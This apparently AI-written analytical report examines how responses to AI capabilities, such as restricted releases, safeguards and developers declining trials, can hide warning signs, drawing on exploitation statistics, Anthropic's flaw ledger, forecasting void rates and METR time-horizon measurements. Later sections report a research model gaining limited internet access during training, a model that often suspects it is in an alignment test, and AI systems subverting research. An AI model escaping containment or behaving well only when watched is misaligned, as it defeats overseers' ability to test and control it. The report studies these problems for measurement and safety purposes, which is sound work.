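The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can hide a rise in attacks, because defenders' searches increase the number of published flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 1,000 of the 50,000 flaws published in a year, or 2%. If defenders publish another 50,000 that nobody attacks, the share falls to 1% even though attackers exploit as many flaws as before. If attackers also double the number they exploit, the share returns to 2% and doesn't show the increase.

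The share was higher in 2025: VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws added to its list of exploited flaws during a period by the number of flaws published in that period (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). Many of the flaws it adds were published before the period. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026), but CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports that attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published that year, which it gives as 1%. Dividing all 884 by CVE.ICU's total gives 1.8%. Comparing the 1% for 2025 with the 1.4% for 2026 would wrongly suggest that the share rose, because the 1% excludes older flaws.

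A total of 1,400 by mid-November would be about 60% higher than 884, well short of a doubling. Even that total is doubtful, because VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Reaching 1,400 would have taken about 900 more in four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly pace. That is possible, but a rounded percentage is weak evidence for it. Direct counts are safer, and they are available for Google from Greig (2026), in *Google*, and for the US government's catalogue from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

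| Who counted exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change in the monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 by the end of June | Up 12% |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | Up 67% |
| US government | 224 | 324 by 27 November | Up at least 45% |

The three organisations use different criteria, and each can count only attacks that somebody noticed. All three counts rose, but more slowly than the number of published flaws.

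Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so some of the flaws found in 2026 will join these lists later. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. He also looked at flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, a group that should grow if attackers use AI to find flaws before defenders do. Their share of all exploited flaws fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, and their number fell from about 128 per half-year to 116. Up to June, there was little sign that AI had helped attackers much in finding new flaws.

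Garrity concluded in July that AI's abilities in this field had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The Next Web wrote that the wave of attacks described in the warnings "has not happened". Garrity added, however, that the risk was real and that access to the strongest models would probably help defenders more than attackers.

Garrity's evidence about attacks is good, but it doesn't support a conclusion about AI's abilities. The half-year ended 84 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list was 80 days. Most potential attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, but such credit goes mostly to people who report flaws so that someone can fix them, not to criminals who use AI to find flaws.

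### Few fixes in Anthropic's ledger

Another measure of the response is how many flaws it fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and a dashboard of totals. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger of 2 November marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidate flaws and 629 patched ones. The fix rate therefore depends heavily on which figures are used to calculate it.

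| Fixes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,083 reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The lowest rate is misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 fixes include some by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report.

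The ledger and the dashboard also show different trends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic because its total of candidate flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 patches on the dashboard in September, which means the dashboard gained 208 over the same two months. This is still slow compared with the growth in candidates, but much faster than the ledger suggests.

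Both figures mainly measure how much time people have to check and fix flaws. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step, and it has sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers, leaving the review to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

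The ledger omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. The visible part of Project Glasswing is therefore too small to have kept attacks down by itself. The partners' own fixes might have done more, but outsiders can't count them.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's (2026) summary of the annual data breach report by Verizon, a telecoms company.

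### The rise in the autumn

On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had at that point seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

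According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the rise to attackers combining automated tools, meant for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

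Japan's figures rose even more steeply. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least eight times the earlier rate. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches, but the regulator counted them regardless of the tools the attackers had used.

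Both series depend on reporting. After months of warnings, organisations may look harder for intrusions and be quicker to blame AI for them. The NCSC also finds the current tools noisy and easy to detect, which makes AI-assisted attacks easier to count. It warns that future tools may be stealthier, in which case the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number grows.

Direct tests avoid this difficulty. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), its main evidence was that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. The institute could observe this in its own test environment, regardless of how well defenders were protecting real systems.

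### How much the response hid

Someone who watched only for a rise in AI-assisted attacks would have seen it in September at the earliest, about five months after Anthropic announced the capability. The restricted release probably caused part of that delay, but criminals take time to adopt any new tool, so some delay would have occurred anyway. The number of attacks the response prevented is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026.

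The response only partly hid the warning sign, because Anthropic controlled only its own model. Criminals could use open models, which no developer can withdraw once people have downloaded them, and those proved good enough to exploit weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years. Defenders had the stronger tool, but they also needed people to confirm each flaw, write a fix and install it, and AI had sped up finding flaws far more than these later steps.

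The defenders' work also left public evidence of the capability, unlike the refusals that ended METR's comparison. When a company uses AI to find a flaw in widely used software, it usually has to tell customers to install a fix, and the flaw often ends up in the public catalogue. The doubling of that catalogue in 2026 therefore partly reflects the defenders' response. A forecaster tracking published flaws would have seen the change by the spring, but tracking the share of flaws that were exploited would have shown a decline.

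## How often responses remove the sign

The six AI cases show how a response can remove a warning sign, but not how often this happens, because somebody had already noticed a problem in each one. Estimating a rate requires indicators that people listed before they knew the outcomes.

### The six cases compared

| Indicator | Condition it needed | Response | What was lost | Did the capability cause the loss? | What people could still see |
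|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's programmer trial | Developers willing to work without AI | Developers withheld tasks or declined to join | Times for the tasks AI probably helped most | Mostly, though lower pay contributed | Surveys, transcripts, comparisons between models |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | An estimate of progress without AI, and published evidence | Staff used Claude throughout their work, and Anthropic redacted evidence | AI's share of the speed-up | Partly | Capability index scores, METR's conclusions |
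| Training compute | A stable link between compute and capability, and known figures | Developers trained more efficiently and withheld figures | Much of the threshold's meaning | Only slightly so far | Capability scores, outside estimates |
| Metaculus's question on weakly general AI | Somebody to run all four tests | The Loebner Prize closed and researchers moved to other tests | A documented pass or failure | Not for the Loebner Prize, partly for the Atari game | Results on single tests |
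| Biological weapons thresholds | A reason to finish costly trials | Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards early | A firm answer about help for novices | Partly, through what the companies expected | One large laboratory trial, tests without safeguards |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Attackers with access to the capability, and victims who notice | Anthropic restricted its model and defenders searched for flaws | Probably some attacks and some months of warning | Partly | A doubling of published flaws, test scores |

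METR's trial is the clearest example of a response removing a sign. The clearest counterexample is the Loebner Prize, which ended when its sponsor died, while chatbots were still poor. In most other cases, a response was only part of the cause, alongside something that would have happened anyway, such as commercial secrecy or the time criminals take to adopt a new tool.

Some of the lost information still exists. Anthropic's staff can read the evidence that the company redacted from METR's report, and an AI company knows its own training compute, so disclosure would restore the sign for everyone else. Disclosure would not tell METR how long the tasks that developers withheld would have taken, because nobody timed them. Nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, either.

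The developers in METR's trial were reacting to tools they already used every day, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI added biology safeguards because of what they thought their models might be able to do. The developers' refusals are therefore better evidence of what AI can do than the safeguards are.

### Published rates of void questions

Void questions are the easiest lost signs to count because forecasting sites mark them. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8% across all topics and causes, from careless wording to a discontinued statistic. Nobody appears to have published a separate rate for AI questions, or for questions that became void because people responded to a capability, and there may not be enough data to calculate one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research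 organisation RAND, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Bosse and colleagues also studied 1,499 questions that their system had written about events in late 2025. An expert checked a random 100 and concluded that three should be void, all because data were unavailable, not because of something AI could do. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of figures for one question, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the data needed to answer them.

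The void rate also depends on who settles the questions. The automated system that Bosse and colleagues used voided five of the 1,499. They estimate from the expert's sample that about 3.9% (about 58) should have been void. The Google model that did most of the settling tended to accept search results at face value, and on its own it would have voided none.

Such mistakes are most likely when the correct answer is "no", because somebody has to establish that an event did not happen. If news searches find no American attack on Greenland, there almost certainly wasn't one. But the United States could add five names to a sanctions list without much press coverage, and the Google model got a question of that kind wrong. A search also finds nothing when an AI capability is kept secret, so the question may be settled as "no", as the one about North Korea's missile was, instead of being voided.

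One AI question was annulled in the 2025 contest that Metaculus ran with the blog Astral Codex Ten. It asked whether Americans would be able to order a Starbucks delivery through a major AI system before 2026. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) shows that the question opened on 10 January and was annulled on 30 January, when forecasters put the chance at 75%. The contest had 33 questions, on politics and international events as well as AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* counts 32 that reached a definite answer, which leaves one, or 3%.

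Metaculus's page gives no reason for voiding the question. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten blamed the wording, which is plausible because people had only 20 days to change their behaviour. Only some of the 33 questions were about AI, so the void rate among those must have been higher than 3%, but one voided question is too few to say how much higher.

Metaculus also annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about making forecasts on Metaculus itself. It had 185 forecasters and a median date of August 2032. On a related question, forecasters gave a 98% chance that AI would beat professional forecasters in a tournament by 2030. Annulling a question therefore doesn't always end forecasting of the capability, because other questions may measure nearly the same thing.

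### Thirty AI forecasts

Two other lists are mainly about AI and have published outcomes or progress reports for their items. AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked 11 questions about 2025. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In January, Cotra made 19 predictions for 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave ten of them early scores in the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

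The count below is this reference's own, and another reader might classify a few items differently. It uses five categories:

- **Settled as written:** the measure that the item names gave the answer.
- **Settled by judgement:** somebody gave an answer but had to substitute, approximate or interpret something.
- **Void:** the item closed without an answer.
- **Unsettled although the capability seems present:** other evidence suggests that AI can do it, but nobody has shown this on the item's own terms.
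- **Still open:** the deadline has not passed and none of the above applies.

The survey's results are final. Cotra last updated her ten scored predictions on 13 August 2026 and her prediction about long software tasks in March. Her other eight predictions remain open until 31 December.

| List | Items | Settled as written | Settled by judgement | Void | Unsettled although the capability seems present | Still open |
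|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cotra's predictions for 2026 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 14 |

No response removed the sign in any of the 16 items that are not open. Four of the 16 lack an answer, but for reasons other than a response removing the sign.

| Item without an answer | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
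| OpenAI's persuasion rating reaches High | OpenAI removed the category | Obsolescence |
| Longest software task AI completes half the time | The test became too easy to measure the best models | Saturation |
| AI writes a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | AI solved open problems, but people doubted it could explain the work well enough | Poor wording |
| AI makes a decent two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Similar games exist, but probably with more human help than the item allows | Nobody ran the exact test |

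The software item shows how quickly saturation can overtake a forecast. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January the longest time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

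The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were still hard for the model. Only 19 were thought to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. She guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, but doubted METR could write new tasks fast enough to measure it. She also questioned whether the measure would still mean much, since people can divide a month's work into smaller tasks. These measurement problems did not depend on anyone refusing to take part or hiding a result.

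Settling an item by judgement can be harmless. The winning score of 82% on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, came from Anthropic, whose model solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had reproduced. Including the missing task would have made the score 80% or 82.5%, a change of about two percentage points at most.

The substitution on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, could have mattered more. A score of 1 matches a strong human solution, and forecasters had predicted 1.1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a final score of 1.13, but on only five of the seven problems. The highest possible score differs widely between problems. It averages 1.82 over all seven, but could average between 1.54 and 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing. Earlier in the year, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) had used a five-problem score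 read off a graph.

Forecasters can also wrongly expect a sign to disappear. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and suggested two main reasons for the error. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because those would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported its score. Anyone who raises an estimate to allow for hidden results needs evidence that people are hiding them.

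### A response that made a sign appear

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The median forecast was 30%, and the question resolved as "yes". Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise.

OpenAI first applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence, so that claim reads too much into it. The rating shows what OpenAI did, but not whether the model could have helped a novice succeed. A similar question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, is about the score that OpenAI reports before safeguards. Deciding whether a precaution counts as such a score takes judgement, so the item belongs in that column of the count.

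Precaution can therefore cause a false alarm as well as hide a real one. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, seeing the sign raised the probability of the capability from 30% to 89%. If companies also gave precautionary ratings in half of the cases without the capability, seeing a rating would raise it only to about 44%.

### Thresholds that companies revise

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated four kinds of risk, including persuasion, on four levels. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that persuasion would rise from medium to high during 2025, but the item became void when OpenAI removed the category in April. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September. Neither company's ratings could therefore track how persuasive AI became over the whole year.

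Anthropic has revised its thresholds too, narrowing the one for help to novices and loosening the one for AI research. The company has met the looser version, so the new wording didn't let it avoid its commitment. But anyone comparing its April and November statements on AI research has to account for the change in wording as well as the change in AI.

The five categories work less well for thresholds, because a company can act on a threshold without finding out whether its model has crossed it. The following count, also this reference's own, covers four thresholds at two companies. It leaves out the rest of those companies' frameworks and all of Google DeepMind's.

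| Threshold | Latest position in 2026 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help for novices (CB-1) | Difficult to say, with safeguards in place | Unsettled, partly because of a response |
| Anthropic, replacing rare experts (CB-2) | Not crossed by Claude Mythos 5, with less confidence than before | Still open |
| Anthropic, faster AI research | Met, on the basis of expected progress | Settled by judgement |
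| OpenAI, High in biology | Rated High, at first as a precaution | Settled by judgement |

None of the four was settled as written. A response helped keep CB-1 unsettled, and OpenAI's answer first came from a precaution. Strictly, CB-1 doesn't belong in the fourth category of the forecast count either, because it isn't clear that the capability is present.

One threshold in four is a higher share than none in 16, but the samples are tiny, and these four thresholds were chosen because their histories were already known to be complicated. Still, a higher share is to be expected for thresholds, because companies write them so that somebody will respond, often early. Several of the survey's items, such as AI companies' revenue or the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem, are unlikely to prompt such a response.

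### Why the forecast count is probably too low

Finding no removed signs among 16 forecasts is weak evidence that removals are rare. If responses removed the sign in 17% of such forecasts, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. This calculation assumes the 16 are independent and typical of AI forecasts, and there are good reasons to think they aren't typical.

People who write forecasting questions try to avoid ones that would be hard to settle. Astral Codex Ten asked its readers for questions about objective outcomes that would be known by the end of the year. *Long list of AI questions* marks some of its entries as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort, and a forecasting tournament would probably leave those out. Planned Obsolescence notes that Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. A question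 about a dangerous capability that a company might keep secret is less likely to be included.

Both lists also cover only about a year ahead, which gives people little time to respond. METR's first trial kept a mostly intact comparison group in early 2025, but by the following winter its second trial had serious problems keeping one. A question written in 2020 about the 2030s leaves much more time for people's responses to remove whatever it depends on.

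Cotra's 14 open items cause a different bias. A success can settle a prediction at any time, as when several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, but a prediction that AI will fail can't be confirmed until the deadline. An early count therefore contains many visible successes and few doubtful outcomes. One open item is already doubtful, because Cotra couldn't tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party and thought it might be able to with more effort and money than a party is worth.

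Some of her open items may never be tested directly. She defines AI research as nearly fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress by less than 25%, but no company is likely to try this. Her prediction about self-sufficient AI depends on whether AI systems could survive and multiply if all humans died, in which case nobody would be left to record the result. Such items can help state a belief precisely, but someone has to judge whether they have been met.

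Finally, people notice that a sign is missing only if they were looking for it. METR knew about the withheld tasks because it asked developers. If it had published only the measured speed-up and its confidence interval, readers would have had little reason to suspect a gap. A removed sign can also go unnoticed when a question settles as "no". Suppose AI gains the capability in 100 questions, and responses remove the sign in 20 of them. If 14 of the 20 settle as "no", four stay open and two become void, counting only the void questions would give a removal rate of 2% when the true rate is 20%.

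Cases that people collect because they are interesting have the opposite bias. Responses played some part in most of the six cases compared above, but that doesn't show how often responses remove warning signs in general. The evidence is consistent with a low rate among ordinary one-year forecasts and a higher rate among tripwires for dangerous capabilities, but it is too limited to estimate either.

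### Two borderline cases

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October that year, after a research model had gained limited internet access. For 11 days, this response halted the tests that might have shown what else those models could do. Little was probably lost, because the pause was short and OpenAI disclosed it. A six-month pause would leave a larger gap, since the models would keep their existing abilities while nobody tested them.

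The changes made after the incident may matter more for later observers. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If no model reaches the internet during training next year, that could be because the models behave better or because the containment has improved. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, which provides some evidence of how well it works. But the absence of another incident would be much weaker evidence about the models' behaviour than it would have been before the changes.

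A model that suspects it is being tested creates a similar uncertainty without any human response. Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in ordinary use. Once a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour may be normal or may occur only when it thinks somebody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't show that considering the possibility made the model behave better.

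A model recognising that it is being tested does not count as a response, because the definition covers only what people do. It is not saturation either, because a model may recognise a harder task as a test just as easily. More realistic tests would help for a while, but a more capable model may also be better at noticing how they still differ from ordinary use.

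## How to keep a warning sign observable

Most remedies for a lost warning sign have to be in place before the sign disappears. Researchers cannot add a comparison group to a trial after the participants have left, or calibrate a new test against an old one that every model already passes. The five remedies below deal with saturation, missing comparison groups, measures whose meaning changes, secrecy, and blank records that nobody knows how to interpret.

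### Linking an old test to its replacement

When a test saturates, researchers can write a harder one, but the trend breaks unless they can connect the two sets of scores. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI says Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, an earlier set of exam questions, but it is difficult to say how much harder.

Researchers can connect the two tests by giving both to the same models. If a model's score depends only on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty, they can measure that gap in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A score of 50% means the model's ability equals the test's difficulty, 88% means it is about 2 units higher, and 98% means it is about 4 units higher.

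| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Ability, with the old test at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 88% | 4 |

The scores of A and B both put the new test 2 units above the old one, so researchers can place later models on the same scale using the new test alone. They have to link the two tests while some models still get middling scores on both. Misjudging a score of 50% by one percentage point changes the estimated gap between the tests by 0.04 units, but mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.7. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies broadly the same idea to many benchmarks at once.

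METR uses human working time as its common unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and estimates how long the others would take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. With a β of 0.6, it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Because *h* is in hours, METR can add longer tasks without changing the unit.

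In January 2026, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The effect of this increase shows in the confidence intervals that METR (2026), Metavert and Cotra give for two Claude models.

| Model and set of tasks | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 11 |
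| Opus 4.5, extended tasks | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 4 |
| Opus 4.6, extended tasks | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The extension made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise and hardly changed it, as a good link should. But Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and did so well on the extended tasks that its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before the extension. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

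METR extended the tasks again in November, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, each doubling took slightly more than six months. At the current pace, if the longest tasks in a set are eight times the best model's time horizon, the horizon will reach them after three doublings, or in less than 11 months.

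Each extension also costs more than the last. At $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first programmer trial, paying three people to attempt a 40-hour task costs $18,000, and a 320-hour task would cost $144,000. That is probably one reason most human times in the November set are estimates. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

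Statisticians and METR's own staff have found several other weaknesses in the scale:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.
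- The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed up the estimate.
- A small number of tasks can have a large effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the same model's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.
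- *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, objects that many of the tasks resemble the cybersecurity and machine-learning problems that companies deliberately train on.

The measured pace of improvement is more robust than the measured level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tripwire set at a time horizon of 24 hours might therefore go off about eight months early or late, at the old rate of doubling. A tripwire based on a change in pace would be safer, although the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which has not been tested.

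A more basic objection is that a scale can remain usable but become a worse measure of what people want to know. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours, but real assignments are also messier than test tasks.

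METR has added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models design AI evaluations and METR's staff decide whether METR could use them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff have not found a usable one yet, though Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 came close. These tasks are far from saturated, but there are few of them and people have to mark every answer.

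### Preserving a comparison without AI

METR's second programmer trial lost the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most, and harder tasks would not have fixed this. One alternative METR listed was a shorter, more intensive trial, perhaps with higher pay. Developers who won't work without AI for months might agree to do so for two days.

An organiser could recruit 50 developers and take their next tasks, in order, from each project's existing to-do list. The organiser would then draw lots to pick two days for each developer to work without AI. Developers could not choose which tasks to submit, and the fixed order would stop them from saving the AI-friendly ones for later. Paying for the days without AI at $150 an hour would cost $120,000.

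However, a task that takes 20 hours by hand doesn't fit in two days, and AI may save the most time on such tasks. Longer trials become more expensive as AI improves. METR's first trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, which took roughly $74,000 of developers' time. If the tasks took 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, a trial of 246 tasks would cost about $406,000, nearly all of it for work done without AI.

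The main objection is that people who have used AI for years no longer represent people without it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Suppose a task took a developer five hours before AI and takes two with it. If the developer is out of practice and now needs six hours by hand, a trial would measure a threefold speedup, although the developer is only 2.5 times as fast as before AI.

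In a staggered-access study, an organiser gives a new model to a randomly chosen half of the participants when it comes out and keeps the rest on the old one for four weeks. This avoids taking away a tool that people already depend on. METR's November pilot, which compared people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, shows that this kind of comparison is feasible.

Researchers can link a series of these trials, as they can link successive tests, by multiplying the results. If four generations of models make people 1.3, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.8 times as fast as the generation before, the last makes them about 4.9 times as fast as they were at the start. If each figure could be off by 20%, independently of the others, the product could be off by about 44%. The product gives the speedup over working without AI only if the first trial took place while there were still people working without AI to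 compare against. It also assumes that the gains apply to the same kind of task throughout.

Rationing access to a model could also provide a comparison group. Organisations have to apply for Anthropic's strongest models. If more suitable organisations apply than Anthropic can admit, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how quickly those admitted and those turned away fix flaws. The lottery would not reduce the number of organisations with access. But Anthropic would have good reason to admit a power company before a small software firm, so the lottery would have to be among similar applicants.

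### Tracking measures that fail for different reasons

Inside an AI company, everyone may already use the newest model, so neither kind of comparison is easy to arrange. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking many imperfect metrics together. These include scores on research tests, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and incidents in which an AI system subverts the research.

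Another proposed metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. Combining it with a count of researchers would help detect AI's growing role in a laboratory that progresses at its old pace because it hires fewer people as AI does more.

| Situation | Spending on staff | Spending on capital | Capital share | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 million | $50 million | 50% | 100 |
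| AI replaces half of the researchers | $25 million | $75 million | 75% | 50 |
| The price of chips doubles | $50 million | $100 million | 67% | 100 |

The capital share rises in both of the later situations, and only the number of researchers distinguishes them. That number would also be misleading by itself, because a company might cut staff after losing money.

Adding metrics helps only if different events would make them unusable. Suppose a company tracks four metrics and has a 30% chance of losing each. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.8%. But if there is a 20% chance that the company stops publishing everything, and the remaining risk to each metric is independent, the chance of losing all four is about 20%. Four metrics released by one communications department are therefore not much safer than one. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups use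 public sources to estimate the number of researchers and how computing power is divided. A company can't withdraw these estimates as easily as its own metrics.

Disagreement between measures can be informative too, and only someone who follows more than one will see it. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, the MCI, show no corresponding change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use a longer output.

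Chan and colleagues consider surveys, research tests and counts of staff and spending fairly straightforward to collect. Randomised comparisons of people and AI take much more work, as do reviews of the errors that oversight missed. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the industry. Industry-wide figures can hide the company that has automated the most. If AI does 20% of the research at each of four companies and 70% at a fifth, the average across the five is 30%.

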